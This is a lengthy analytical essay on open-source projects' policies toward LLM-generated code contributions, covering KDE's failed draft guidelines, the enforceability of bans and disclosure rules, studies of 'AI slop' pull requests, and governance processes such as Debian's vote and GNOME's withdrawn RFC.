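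Another reader disagreed with that last point, writing that being deceived into accepting LLM-written code was more ethical than accepting it knowingly, because nobody can blame the victim of a lie. This is a fair answer for people who mainly want KDE not to take part in something they consider wrong. It doesn't help those who worry about copied code, because the same lines end up in KDE either way. A third reader wanted KDE to punish everyone it caught to deter the rest, but deterrence is weak when KDE can rarely catch anyone.

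The history of the naming rule is messier than Graham's account. Josh (2023), in *Questions about real name policy*, asked KDE's developers what the rule was and reported that a chat channel had agreed only that "we don't know". KDE's server rejected some names, and people got round the check by putting a space in their username. Another contributor had found a 2020 message denying that KDE had any real-name policy, and a wiki page requiring a full name. Cooksley (2023), in *Questions about real name policy*, saw no conflict between the two, because the 2020 message meant the legal name that governments use. According to the discussion under Graham and Veness's post, the name still needed a space in it when Graham made the comparison.

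KDE had ended up with a requirement that a program could check but that didn't verify the contributor's identity. A ban on AI could become similarly limited, in practice catching only people whose descriptions sounded like a chatbot's.

The comparison is weaker for what KDE would lose by relaxing a rule. A participant explained that the further a name is from the legal one, the harder it is to reach someone about copyright. A working email address solves most of that problem, so KDE could lose little by relaxing the rule on names. No similar substitute would satisfy people who object to how companies train their models, because they object to the way the contributor made the code.

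### Other rules that depend on good faith

Supporters of a ban replied in the 2026 thread that KDE already trusts people to keep rules it can't check. One gave the example of a contributor who writes code on company time and may not own it. KDE can't find out, but it can't legally accept the code. The opponent of the ban asked where KDE had written such a rule, and said it had none because nobody could enforce it. The answer was that any free-software project implicitly has one.

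Another participant pointed to the Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors to some projects confirm that they have the right to submit their code. KDE has a similar clause, and people can lie about that too. The participant argued that if the risk of lying is a reason not to ban AI, KDE might as well drop its rules on licences and ownership.

The supporters are right that a rule can be worth having even if KDE can't check it. Zahorodnii had objected to permitting copied code when he commented on Lahtinen's draft, even though he accepted that KDE can't verify where code comes from.

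Still, two differences make the rule on ownership easier to uphold. The owner of stolen code may find it later and can compare the two versions line by line, but nobody can compare Liu's code with what he would have typed without Copilot. Contributors also broadly agree that they shouldn't submit stolen code, while they disagree about LLMs, and a rule that depends on conscience works badly on people who see nothing wrong in what they are doing. A ban on LLMs would not remove the problem of stolen code. In the 2025 thread where Klöcker discussed copyright, another participant noted that people can submit stolen proprietary code without any AI.

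One participant thought better wording would solve the problem and suggested QEMU's. Maintainers can enforce QEMU's rule because they only have to believe, not prove, that a contribution contains AI-generated content. But their belief is least reliable for skilled users' code, and a beginner with an odd style could have a patch rejected over a suspicion they can't disprove.

### Petridis's proposal for GNOME

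Petridis agrees that nobody can enforce the ban he wants for GNOME. So far, only individual GNOME projects have policies, as a participant in *Does GNOME has an official stance on LLM usage?* pointed out. His proposed text begins by committing GNOME to prioritize the social and human side of making software together. The ban also covers anything people host on GNOME's servers. Contributors "might be asked to prove" that their code complies, and GNOME might ban anyone who tries to get round the rule.

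He adds example guidelines for judging a submission. Contributors must explain their changes, speak for themselves, and solve the underlying problem, not just its symptoms.

His reasons concern recruitment more than enforcement. He thinks few talented young people will want to spend their free time reviewing chatbot output for the benefit of a handful of companies. Companies have abandoned parts of GNOME before, so he would rather recruit a hundred new people who each give a little time than hope that employers keep ten overworked engineers. On this view, a contributor who secretly uses Copilot does limited damage, because newcomers still see a community that values work done by people.

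A participant in the Python forum thread *I am concerned about LLM code in Python* argued similarly that no policy is fully enforceable, but that a policy shifts the moral responsibility to those who break it and often reduces misbehaviour. Otherwise, the participant wrote, projects would have no use for codes of conduct. This is probably true of people who are unsure whether they may use an LLM. Some of them would stop if they read a clear "no", but KDE's rules didn't include one.

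The demand for proof is the weak part of the proposal. Hardly any contributors can show that they wrote their code without an LLM, even if they can show that they understand it. Linebender asks people not to declare that a change contains no AI-generated content, because such statements are "redundant and unverifiable". If GNOME accepted a good explanation as proof, Liu could pass by explaining his code without mentioning Copilot.

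In KDE's thread, the opponent of unenforceable rules preferred a statement of principle, backed by social stigma instead of formal punishment. A supporter of the ban called this fair and suggested that KDE could ban only what was clearly AI-generated. That would give Petridis most of the social pressure he wants, and maintainers would only have to act on cases they could see.

### Three identical patches

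Suppose Plasma's panel crashes when someone unplugs a monitor, because the code keeps using a screen that no longer exists. Adding two lines to check that the screen is still there prevents the crash. Anna finds the cause and writes the lines by hand. Boris has an LLM find the cause and write the fix, then tests it until he understands it as well as Anna does. Clara submits the same two lines but can't say why the check is needed.

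| Contributor | March guidelines | Second draft | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Merge | Merge | Merge |
| Boris | Merge | Merge | Refuse if he mentions the LLM, otherwise merge |
| Clara | The maintainer may refuse | Refuse, with a rule to cite | Refuse if she used an LLM and the maintainer finds out |

The maintainer can't tell the patches apart by reading them. A short conversation would single out Clara, who can't answer questions about her own fix, but it wouldn't distinguish Anna from Boris.

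Clara's case shows why the draft needed both of the main conditions that Mills reported. Her code looks exactly like a competent programmer's, so only the requirement to understand it rules out her contribution. A ban on AI might not apply to her, for instance if she had copied the lines from an old forum post. A sensible maintainer might still merge her two-line fix and explain it to her, but nobody could safely do that with 500 lines.

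Boris understands his fix, so the draft would let him contribute it whatever he said about the LLM. Under the ban, the outcome depends on what he says. He could lie, as the argument in the thread predicts, but he could also admit using the LLM, stop using it, or spend his free time on another project. Or he could learn the cause of the crash from the LLM and type the two lines himself. KDE would then have to decide whether that counts as AI-written code. Petridis's wording seems to allow it if the LLM only explained the fault, but a rule like QEMU's against code derived from AI output might not.

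### Demands a reviewer can check

LibreOffice's policy of November 2026, which Saunders summarised, would let Boris contribute, but under more conditions than Graham's draft sets. He would have to get permission before using the LLM, disclose it in the commit, and explain every changed line in his own words. He could not use an LLM for commit messages, comments, bug reports or messages to other people. The policy also bars LLMs from some parts of LibreOffice's code.

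A reviewer can test a contributor's explanation by asking what would happen without a particular line, then changing the situation slightly and asking again. In a written exchange, an LLM could supply the answers, as Zahorodnii had feared, but the contributor is likely to slip up when relaying several rounds of them, and a call would settle most doubts.

The other conditions depend more on honesty. A reviewer can see whether a change touches a closed area, but not whether an LLM wrote it. They can check that a contributor got permission only if the contributor discloses needing it. If Boris says nothing, he avoids both requirements.

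The permission rule still helps contributors who mean to obey it. Boris would ask before he spent a weekend on the work, and a maintainer could tell him then that this part of the program is too delicate. He would also have less reason to lie than under a ban, because he could use the tool with permission. That advantage would disappear if maintainers nearly always refused.

GNOME's extension reviewers based their rule on signs of AI use in the code. According to Linux Magazine's *Gnome Says No to AI-Generated Extensions*, these include large amounts of unnecessary code, inconsistent style, calls to functions that don't exist, and comments that serve as prompts for an LLM. Javad Rahmatzadeh, who spends nearly six hours a day reviewing extensions, can point to each of these in the code. Most are faults no matter who wrote the code, so denying AI use doesn't excuse them. Boris's two lines would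 pass, and this rule gives him no reason to hide how he wrote them.

### Whether disclosure helps reviewers

Disclosure is hard to check, but it restricts contributors much less than a ban, since they can admit to using AI and still have their code accepted. In July 2026 Qt's developers discussed whether disclosure was worthwhile. As a reviewer, Axel Spoerl wanted to find out quickly whether someone had used AI as an aid while still owning the code. Lorn Potter thought every medium or large patch made with AI should have a clear note in the commit message.

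Bornemann feared that such a note would become an excuse for not understanding the code. Potter replied that it alerts reviewers, and that submitters must always know what they are submitting, whether a machine or another developer helped them. A note does no harm if the reviewer holds the submitter to that duty, but a tired reviewer may accept "the AI wrote that part" as an answer.

Zahorodnii, who reviews patches for KDE, had never found the Assisted-by tag useful. He also objected to alerting reviewers to LLM use. He argued that they should be equally thorough with every patch, because otherwise they fall into a dangerous habit of being careful only with some. That is a good standard, but KDE has too few reviewers to study every change closely. They already look harder at a stranger's patch than at one from a colleague of ten years. Knowing that an LLM wrote a patch could help them decide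 what to check for, such as calls to functions that don't exist. But they shouldn't be reassured when a patch has no note, since the people most likely to leave it out are those with something to hide.

Rutledge's case for disclosure, to which Zahorodnii replied, was more about the code's history than its review. He pointed out that programmers usually say when a tool has generated a file, and credit a colleague who did a substantial part of the work. Years later, someone who finds a strange line looks up the commit to learn what its author was thinking. If an LLM wrote the line, there may be no such thinking to find, and knowing that would save time.

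A note can also let reviewers who object to AI leave the patch to a colleague instead of spending a free evening on work they would rather not support. This only works if other reviewers are willing to take the patch, and if contributors don't learn that admitting to using AI means waiting months for a review.

Disclosure also needs a threshold, because almost every code editor now suggests completions. Linebender uses a rule of thumb for Rust code, where a semicolon usually ends an instruction. Contributors should disclose Copilot's suggestions as LLM-written code once they contain several semicolons. They don't have to mention an LLM they used only for debugging, exploring the code or checking spelling. Under that rule, Boris would probably have to disclose his fix if he pasted it from the LLM, but not if the LLM had only found the fault.

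KDE's wiki and Graham's draft both rejected the tag, but KDE could get much of its benefit if people named the AI tool in the merge request, where the reviewer would see it before reading the code. Lahtinen had no objection to this. But anyone investigating a line of code five years later would have to look up the old merge request, and a user who wanted to avoid AI-written programs would have to search through thousands of merge requests.

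## How much harm low-quality AI submissions do and what reduces it

Almost everyone in KDE's dispute thought slop was a burden, whatever else they believed about AI. But KDE has published no count of the slop merge requests it receives, closes or flags, so outsiders can't tell the size of the "flood" Graham described.

### What KDE's developers reported

The nearest thing to a figure is an estimate Graham gave in November 2025, in the comments on one of his and Veness's news posts. He wrote that he and others had rejected "probably hundreds" of worthless LLM contributions over the past few years. He included invented bug reports and extremely long feature requests, so merge requests were only part of the total. If he meant between 200 and 900 over three years, KDE as a whole was getting roughly one to six a week.

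In the same discussion, a commenter described the first merge request of this kind to Dolphin, KDE's file manager. The code was poor, and the contributor took no responsibility for it. The contributor then closed the request, having put in less effort than the reviewer. "This can't scale," the commenter wrote. This was only one request, but it wasted a reviewer's time, and KDE is short of reviewers.

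Maintainers on GitHub, the biggest code-hosting site, began to flag far more slop during 2026. If Graham was the participant in *(Sorry to bring up a contentious topic) KDE & AI/LLM policy* who saw no problem in spring 2026, his change of mind by late summer fits that trend.

### The study of 1,786 flagged pull requests

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) counted pull requests (GitHub's name for merge requests) that maintainers had flagged as AI slop. They started with 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects. Maintainers often rename or label a request they consider slop, so the researchers searched titles and labels for terms such as "slop" and "ai spam". They found 1,959 requests. Raskin checked these by hand and removed 173 false matches.

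The remaining 1,786 date from July 2024 to July 2026. Maintainers flagged a handful a month until autumn 2025. The number then rose from 62 requests opened in January 2026 to 342 in May, and stayed above 320 in June and July.

Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged requests, and half of those had fewer than five. Two projects accounted for 42 per cent of the total: Transformers, a library for running AI models, with 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, with 291.

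Of the flagged requests, 97.9 per cent were closed without being merged, half of them within about six hours. Maintainers merged 11, and 27 were still open. A typical request changed 37 lines in two files. Authors disclosed AI use from the start in 13.9 per cent of cases, and in another 1.6 per cent after a maintainer asked.

The researchers also read the discussions to find out why maintainers had flagged or closed each request. Their abstract says most closures came without a reason, but by their own count 439 did, or about a quarter. Most of those were in Transformers and Click. In the other 74 projects, maintainers gave no reason for about one request in ten. The table shows the most common reasons and a few others that matter for the remedies below. A request can have more than one reason.

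| Maintainers' reason | All projects | Without Transformers and Click |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 439 | 100 |
| Breach of the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes that made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
| "Looks AI to me" | 117 | 79 |
| Pointless change | 92 | 73 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicate of another request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
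| Incorrect fix | 64 | 56 |
| Build failure | 42 | 40 |

The figure of 97.9 per cent is weak evidence of the code's quality, because maintainers usually add the word "slop" to a request they have already decided to reject. Nobody independently reassessed the code, so the study can't show how often maintainers flagged good work. Raskin and colleagues admit that some flagged requests may be clumsy work by beginners who used no AI. They are somewhat reassured that only 4.1 per cent of authors protested, but a newcomer whose first patch is labelled "slop" may leave without protesting. To measure wrongful flags, experienced reviewers would have to judge a mixture of flagged and unflagged requests without seeing the labels.

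The study also can't show the total amount of slop. It misses bad requests that maintainers closed without using one of the search terms, and it doesn't cover KDE, which reviews code on its own server. It doesn't measure maintainers' work, either. A typical request stayed open for six hours, but the maintainer may have spent thirty seconds on it.

### Whether projects are overwhelmed

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effect of AI across all submissions, flagged or not. It compared activity in 294 widely used projects in 2025 with a projection of their 2023 and 2024 trends. The projects received 6.8 per cent more pull requests than projected, or about 520 extra a week in total and fewer than two per project. The share that maintainers merged was 1.06 per cent lower than projected.

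These changes are small, although the paper's title compares AI slop to an attack that knocks a server offline. But a few projects could be in serious trouble even if the average changed little, and the data end in December 2025, before most of the flagged requests in Raskin's sample.

About 497 of the 520 extra requests came from people who contributed to the same project more than once, though that includes anyone who submitted ten patches in an afternoon. One-time contributors submitted only slightly more than expected, which doesn't fit the usual picture of strangers who submit one generated patch and disappear. But their merge rate was 18.18 per cent (about nine percentage points) below the projection. Their patches may have got worse, or reviewers may have become less willing to read a stranger's work. The study can't separate these explanations, and it didn't record who had used AI.

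Low-quality AI submissions are probably a minor nuisance for most projects and a serious problem for some. KDE's developers say they are a serious problem for KDE. It has so few reviewers that it would take fewer bad submissions to overwhelm it than to overwhelm a company with paid staff. But without counts of these submissions, nobody can compare KDE with either group of projects.

### Three maintainers in late 2026

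Miguel de Icaza, one of GNOME's founders, maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026), he estimates that about 80 per cent of the pull requests he receives involve AI. A couple of years ago, the AI-written fixes he found in other people's copies of his code hid the symptoms of bugs without fixing the cause. Now most submissions are "in the right ballpark", and people who once only reported bugs send patches. He is grateful for these requests because he learns from each one about a bug that a real user has encountered.

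The patches still need work. Before reading a patch closely, he has Claude and ChatGPT review it, and he says they find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. He also complains of "Promptsplainers", who paste a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and post its reply.

Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a program for querying data, wrote in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026) that the number and size of pull requests had overwhelmed him. Some people submitted more than ten in a day. His review comments often got what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes, and he saw no point in steering an LLM through another person when he could use one himself. Long-standing contributors now sometimes wait weeks for his review, and bigger projects, such as improving how DataFusion joins tables, have slowed down.

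De Icaza and Lamb mostly disagree about how often they get useful requests. De Icaza values a patch because a user needed it, and for the same reason Lamb now gives priority to people who use the software. SwiftTerm is also a smaller project than DataFusion, and de Icaza can afford the best models to check what comes in. Like SwiftTerm, KDE has plenty of users with real bugs to fix, but its shortage of reviewers is closer to DataFusion's.

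Lorenzo Stoakes, who reviewed memory-management code for the Linux kernel, said of slop in November 2026 that "it's pretty much half of what I see, if not more" (Tom's Hardware, *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*). He announced that he had stopped general reviewing but would still review the areas he maintains (TechPowerUp, *Long-Time Linux Kernel Maintainer Inundated With AI-Generated Submissions Steps Down*), so he gave up less than either headline suggests. He blamed the volume of AI-generated patches, their "current throughput", and a rise in good patches could exhaust a reviewer too.

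In the same week, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, thought the surge in AI-prompted patches might have peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). He and Stoakes may both be right, because Torvalds was writing about a test release, which contains code that maintainers have already accepted, while Stoakes was describing his inbox.

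### Limits on open pull requests

In June 2026, GitHub began letting projects cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once (GitHub, 2026). Maintainers can exempt people they trust, and drafts don't count. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that a pull request opened by an AI agent counts towards its user's limit. DataFusion has also introduced a limit.

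The evidence that limits are effective is praise from maintainers. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT told GitHub that the limits had "helped us want to review pull requests again", and Mike McQuaid of Homebrew said they kept outside contributions at a level his project could handle. GitHub published these statements to promote its own feature and gave no before-and-after figures.

Raskin's data suggest that a limit would reduce slop only modestly. The 1,786 flagged requests came from 1,074 people, most of whom had opened only one. Even a rule allowing each person a single request ever would have blocked at most 712 of the requests, or 40 per cent. GitHub's limit is much looser, because people can open another request once one is closed, and maintainers close most slop within hours. A limit would stop someone from dumping ten patches on a project in a day, the problem that led DataFusion to adopt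 one.

The cost to newcomers is low, because few beginners need several requests open at the same time. KDE would need an equivalent for GitLab.

### Filtering by the sender's record

Lamb also chooses whose work he reads first. He puts users of the software first, then favours people who have contributed before, requests that another contributor has approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. Transformers has a bot that flags new accounts and people who copy an unusual number of projects within a day. Since late October, GitHub has let projects exempt people from its limits by account age or past merged requests, according to Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), which the magazine labels as AI-generated.

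A maintainer can check an account's age in seconds, but reading the code might take an hour. However, the filter also catches honest beginners, and no study has measured how many. Lamb concedes that newcomers now need a track record to get reviewed and can't build one without reviews, but he trusts that motivated people will find a way. Hynek Schlindenbuch had no record at KDE when he submitted the virtual-desktop feature that users had been requesting for twenty years. A strict filter would have put that feature, which took about 200 hours of careful work, at the back of the review queue.

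Suspicion has the same effect even without a formal filter. Rémi Verschelde, a maintainer of the game engine Godot, said in February 2026 that his team had to "second guess every PR from new contributors", according to PC Gamer's *Open-source game engine Godot is drowning in 'AI slop' code contributions*. The only workable solution he saw was money to pay more maintainers.

LLMs also make it harder to teach newcomers, according to mentors whose mailing list archive Afroz and colleagues read. A beginner's mistakes used to show mentors what the beginner had misunderstood, but an LLM hides those mistakes. One mentor's organisation had stopped assigning tasks to newcomers, and another had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. The commenter who described Dolphin's bad merge request thought KDE needed people to learn its code so that they could become reviewers. If KDE turns beginners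 away to save reviewers' time, it may have even fewer reviewers in a few years.

### Automatic tests and AI reviewers

Filters that look at the code are fairer to contributors the project doesn't know. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 people who work on free software which of 11 remedies they would probably adopt. The most popular were stricter automatic tests, chosen by 73 per cent, and closing requests unread if they show obvious warning signs, chosen by 71 per cent. Only 39 per cent would require a verified identity or an endorsement from a trusted member. The survey did not test whether the remedies worked.

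Tests may catch fewer low-quality submissions than their supporters hope, and they can't identify pointless changes. In Raskin's study, maintainers cited a failed build for only 42 of the requests and too little evidence of testing for 67. The true numbers could be higher, because maintainers may have stopped looking once they saw another fault.

An AI reviewer can assess more than a test can, and Graham had wanted KDE to try one. De Icaza's experience is encouraging, but he is an expert who can tell when the model is wrong, and he pays for it himself. In the survey, 48 per cent of respondents would probably use AI as a first filter. People who reject AI on ethical grounds are unlikely to welcome KDE using it to screen submissions.

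### Whether a written policy reduces slop

None of these studies shows that a written policy reduces slop. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 policies, mostly from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 83.3 per cent permitted or encouraged AI in code and 14.9 per cent forbade it. The most common measures against slop were closing requests aggressively, banning users and refusing fully autonomous agents. The study did not examine what happened after projects adopted the policies.

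Raskin and colleagues cite *Making AI Visible, Not Vanished*, a study by Chen, Zimmermann and Trinkenreich of how AI policies affect developers. Its title suggests that policies lead people to disclose their use of AI rather than give it up. That could help reviewers, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of low-quality submissions.

Maintainers' experience gives little reason to expect written rules to greatly reduce low-quality AI submissions. DataFusion already had written AI guidelines when such submissions overwhelmed Lamb. Click and Transformers had the most flagged pull requests in Raskin's sample, although Click has closed a pull request under a rule against all generative AI and Transformers has closed one under a rule against AI in first contributions. But both projects may have written their rules because they were receiving so many low-quality submissions, and they might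 have received even more without the rules.

Emmanuele Bassi wrote a policy in 2026 for GTK, the toolkit GNOME uses to build its programs. He hoped only to protect GTK from the worst of the slop. In *Exit Music for a Film* (Bassi, 2026), which explains why he is taking a break from the project, he recalls that GNOME's projects kept receiving slop in the meantime. He doesn't say whether GTK then received less than the others.

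A policy can still save time after low-quality AI submissions arrive. Maintainers cited a breach of their project's AI policy for 141 of the flagged requests, more often than any other stated reason. Graham wanted KDE's maintainers to have a policy they could cite in this way.

Counting slop flags before and after a new policy would not be enough to test its effect, because the policy itself encourages maintainers to flag slop. The number of flags could rise even while the amount of slop fell. KDE would do better to record how many merge requests come from new contributors, how many it merges and how long reviewers spend on the rest, starting before it adopts a rule.

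## Who decides KDE's rules and where they should be debated

In September 2026, KDE failed to agree on a rule for AI-written code, which it must do before it can test one. Graham blamed "a bunch of people mostly outside of KDE" who disapprove of LLM use. If he is right, KDE mainly needs to keep outsiders from disrupting its discussions, but if many of the objections came from KDE's own contributors, they would have come up in a closed discussion too.

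### Whether outsiders derailed the draft

Graham's timeline supports part of his conclusion. Two people nobody in KDE knew started the quarrel, and comments were locked afterwards. But he says the two were fighting with each other about the morality of AI, so one of them was presumably defending it. That doesn't fit his claim that people who disapprove of LLMs derailed the draft.

Outsiders also couldn't take the draft down, and after the lock KDE's developers could have carried on without them. Someone at KDE still removed the text after the petition had started and the press had picked up the story. Outside pressure may well have prompted the removal, but Graham gives no reason for it, and the developers may also have disagreed among themselves.

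Goodtech distinguished between a revolt by contributors and protests from outside users. But it named none of the contributors, and a journalist can easily use "contributor" for anyone who posts in a discussion.

The petition's signatures are better evidence for Graham, who recognised only one name. But they don't show what KDE's contributors thought of the draft, because a developer who wanted a ban could say so on KDE's own lists and had little reason to sign an outsider's petition.

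In May 2025 Felix Ernst told KDE's developers he was "100% in support" of any anti-AI messaging and policies they might choose. He supported only AI trained entirely on material whose licence allowed it. People also called for a full ban in the forum thread *(Sorry to bring up a contentious topic) KDE & AI/LLM policy*, months before the petition, though it is often unclear which of them work on KDE. None of this shows what they thought of Graham's draft, and Ernst might have welcomed it as better than nothing.

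Outsiders probably caused the lock, then, but there is too little evidence to blame them for the failure of the draft.

### What readers can still check

The mailing lists, the forum threads and Graham's post are still public. Anyone could compare the petition's signatures with KDE's commit records, which would be a better test than Graham's memory. But the comparison would miss some people. When Graham counted changes to plasma-workspace in April, he left out the automatic account that adds translations, so translators don't appear in his figures for that work. Volker Krause still develops KDE's travel app but isn't among the thirty most active people of the past year.

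Only people with access to the hidden thread can tell how many KDE contributors commented and whether the critics among them thought the draft too strict or too lenient. KDE could publish those numbers without naming anyone.

### How KDE makes rules for everyone

KDE made its March guidelines through comments on a mailing list, without a vote. This process suits a community that leaves decisions to the people who do the work, and it is quick when few people care about the outcome. It works badly in a serious dispute because nobody has settled when the discussion ends or how many objections stop a proposal.

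The community holds votes, and had just chosen its three goals by vote. KDE e.V. could also put a question to its members, and it would have good reason to deal with copyright. But telling maintainers which merge requests to accept would go well beyond its legal and financial work.

Graham had promised in 2025 to abide by whatever KDE decided together, but he didn't explain how KDE would decide. His second draft was titled "KDE Proposed LLM Guidelines", according to Goodtech, but he filed it under plasma-workspace. Contributors who worked on other parts of KDE, such as Krita maintainers or Finnish translators, had no particular reason to look there.

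### Who has a say in practice

Maintainers have the most power, because they decide what goes into their own programs. Translators and artists are contributors too, and a rule on AI-written text or AI-made icons would affect them directly. But the lock limited comments to KDE developers, so a translator without a developer account probably couldn't respond to the draft.

Former contributors have some influence but no special rights. Akademy's organisers gave Brucherseifer and Mühlig a slot, but Graham dismissed their idea partly because they had not contributed recently. He judged the petition in a similar way, by whether its signatories were known contributors.

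Recent activity is a rough test, however. Fourteen of the thirty people with the most changes to plasma-workspace over its history were not among the thirty most active in the year to April 2026. Some of those fourteen probably still understand parts of the code better than anyone who works on it now.

Users can report bugs and take part in public discussions. Donors help pay for KDE's work, but donating doesn't give them a say over merge requests.

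### The case for each side

Active contributors have the best claim to decide because they, unlike people who sign a petition, have to apply the rule. Reviewers would have to review AI-written code in their free time if KDE allowed it against their wishes, or turn away help they wanted if KDE banned it. Volunteers can also leave, or quietly ignore a rule they think is foolish. A petition can't show what Plasma's users want, since people who dislike AI are the most likely to sign.

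Users are affected in other ways. They lose work when a bad change crashes the desktop, and most of them can't inspect the code, so they have to trust the people who merge it. KDE also asks them for money, and Linux Magazine reported that Plasma 6.2 would include a request for donations. A reader of Graham and Veness's news series wrote that they would look for another desktop if KDE accepted LLM-written contributions, but KDE doesn't know how many others would do the same.

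Graham's own argument for letting experts use LLMs depends on what users want. In the 2026 forum thread, he feared that users would switch to vibe-coded rivals. He may be right, but this is as much a guess as the claim that most users reject AI. A survey of Plasma's users would help test both claims.

KDE could therefore leave the decision to contributors and still ask users what they think first. Users could answer a survey or write on the forum while contributors worked on the text in a separate place that everyone could read.

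### What the lock and the removal cost

The lock was a reasonable response to the quarrel. Slashdot, quoting The Register, reported that moderators had warned users before restricting comments, and those shut out could still discuss the draft elsewhere.

The removal is harder to justify. It took one person's attack on another out of public view and may have spared KDE's developers more abuse, but it also hid the one document that could have corrected false reports about the draft. The Register reported that the argument continued after the discussion was removed.

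KDE could have hidden the thread and put the text on its wiki. Graham could also have copied the text into his post, so that critics could read the draft and see its instruction to maintainers to reject vibe-coded work. Some would still have objected to the permission for experts.

### Debian's vote

Debian's constitution already let its developers vote on a statement for the whole project before their argument started. Lucas Nussbaum posted a draft to the public voting list in February 2026 (Debian list archive, 2026). According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), the formal discussion ran from 23 July to 13 August and the vote from 15 to 28 August. Only the 1,045 Debian developers could vote, and they cast 425 votes, a turnout of about 41 per cent (Debian vote tally, 2026).

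Developers who disliked a proposal could write their own and find colleagues to second it, and eight proposals reached the ballot. Nussbaum proposed one of them and seconded the one that beat it.

Voters ranked the texts, along with "None of the above". Debian then compared each pair of options by counting how many voters ranked each one above the other. "Responsible Use of Generative AI" won all its comparisons.

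| Option | Against "None of the above" | Against the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ban LLM contributions through the Social Contract | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| Allow AI-assisted contributions with conditions | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| Reject LLMs as far as practical | 176–230 | 127–272 |
| Accept AI contributions for Debian-specific work | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| Responsible use of generative AI (winner) | 281–126 | – |
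| A cautious approach to generative AI | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| Debian is created by humans | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| Avoid LLMs because of climate destruction | 225–176 | 154–244 |

The first option needed a three-to-one majority because it would have changed the Social Contract, Debian's statement of its principles. It didn't get even a simple majority.

The proposal "Debian is created by humans" would have barred AI output from direct contributions, while letting people use AI for research and analysis. More voters preferred it to "None of the above" than the reverse, so it might have passed a yes-or-no vote, though people might have voted differently on such a ballot. The figures suggest that a community can accept a strict rule and still prefer a permissive one. Discussing a single draft, as KDE did, would not reveal that preference.

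Debian's winning text neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Contributors must understand, review and test what they submit. Debian encourages them to disclose AI use but doesn't require it. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that reviewers have no more information about a change than a year earlier. This would be a poor result for KDE, since Graham wanted to give maintainers a clear reason to close slop submissions.

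The ballot was also secret. In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM*, Hertzog (2026) welcomed this because people could vote for what they believed without fear. He would make LLMs disappear if he could, but he also wanted a result that would not divide Debian too much or put off newcomers. He had friends on every side and twice hesitated to publish his views. In KDE's thread, by contrast, people had to express unpopular opinions under their own usernames.

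Debian's process took about six months from Nussbaum's first draft to the result, and it didn't satisfy everyone, as the title of It's FOSS's *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community* indicates. In *Interim Policy on Use of Generative AI*, a participant in F-Droid, a catalogue of free Android apps, suggested borrowing Debian's text so that the lack of a policy would stop blocking work.

The procedure also does not always produce a decision. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) would have declared that AI models released without their training data did not meet Debian's guidelines for free software, but the proposer withdrew it.

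### GNOME's request for comments

GNOME had left the question to its individual projects. *Loupe no longer allows generative AI contributions* announced a ban that a maintainer had simply added to the project's guidelines. On 19 November 2026 Bassi proposed a default for all of GNOME through a request for comments (RFC), in which members discuss a proposal and its author revises it.

Bassi's text barred LLM use in public contributions but allowed it in private. Any GNOME project could replace this default with its own policy. He wrote that this made both people who use LLMs and people who avoid them unhappy, "which reassured me". He expected most of the objections, so he planned to collect those about procedure after the weekend and answer them in the text.

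He never got that far. Allan Day, interim executive director of the GNOME Foundation, which supports the project, had commented on the proposal. Bassi took him to mean that nobody should have opened the RFC without first asking the community and the companies on the Foundation's advisory board, which might move their resources elsewhere. Bassi thought Day misunderstood the process, because an RFC is how GNOME asks its community and the advisory board only gives advice. He also believed that a manager at Red Hat, Day's employer, had used the discussion to make a thinly veiled threat about resources. Then someone complained in another channel that the proposal had come too early and was fracturing the community.

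Day (2026) gave a different account in *On the AI RFC*. He wrote that every Foundation member counted as a stakeholder and that he had commented as one. He had asked GNOME to consider the effect on corporate support, consult its partners, consult the community more actively, and look at more examples from other projects. He wanted the companies' views to inform the RFC and did not mean to overrule it. He denied that Red Hat had told him what to say and wrote that the Foundation had no position on the policy. He also apologised for not handling the situation better, because someone in his job "can never fully swap hats".

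Both men may be describing the same comment honestly. A member may ask about sponsors, but the question carries more weight when it comes from the person who runs the Foundation. Readers can judge Day's comment for themselves because he linked to it, but they can't do the same with the comments on Graham's draft.

Bassi withdrew the proposal and took a break from GNOME, and Day wrote that other volunteers had stepped back too. The withdrawal left GNOME without a common policy. Letting projects opt out hadn't prevented the conflict, although KDE might expect such a clause to satisfy maintainers who disagree.

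Bassi shares Graham's complaint that public discussions attract people with "barely any skin in the game". But he blames insiders for what happened to his proposal, and a discussion limited to GNOME's members would still have included Day.

### The QGIS proposal

On 31 March 2026 Nyall Dawson suggested in *Floating an idea* that QGIS block all AI-based contributions from people who are not core developers. He wanted to tighten the existing "human in the loop" policy, which QGIS had adopted as a first step. Under his rule, permission to use AI would have depended partly on a contributor's standing in the project.

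Anyone on the developers' list could reply. Tim Sutton asked whether the ban would cover only the program's code or also documentation, translations and summaries of data. QGIS had not adopted the ban by June, when Dawson still described the existing policy as "quite permissive". He proposed a different change that month in the thread *Tightening AI submission policy?* He was worried by a conflict over AI at PostGIS, a related project that adds map data to a database, and wanted to avoid one at QGIS.

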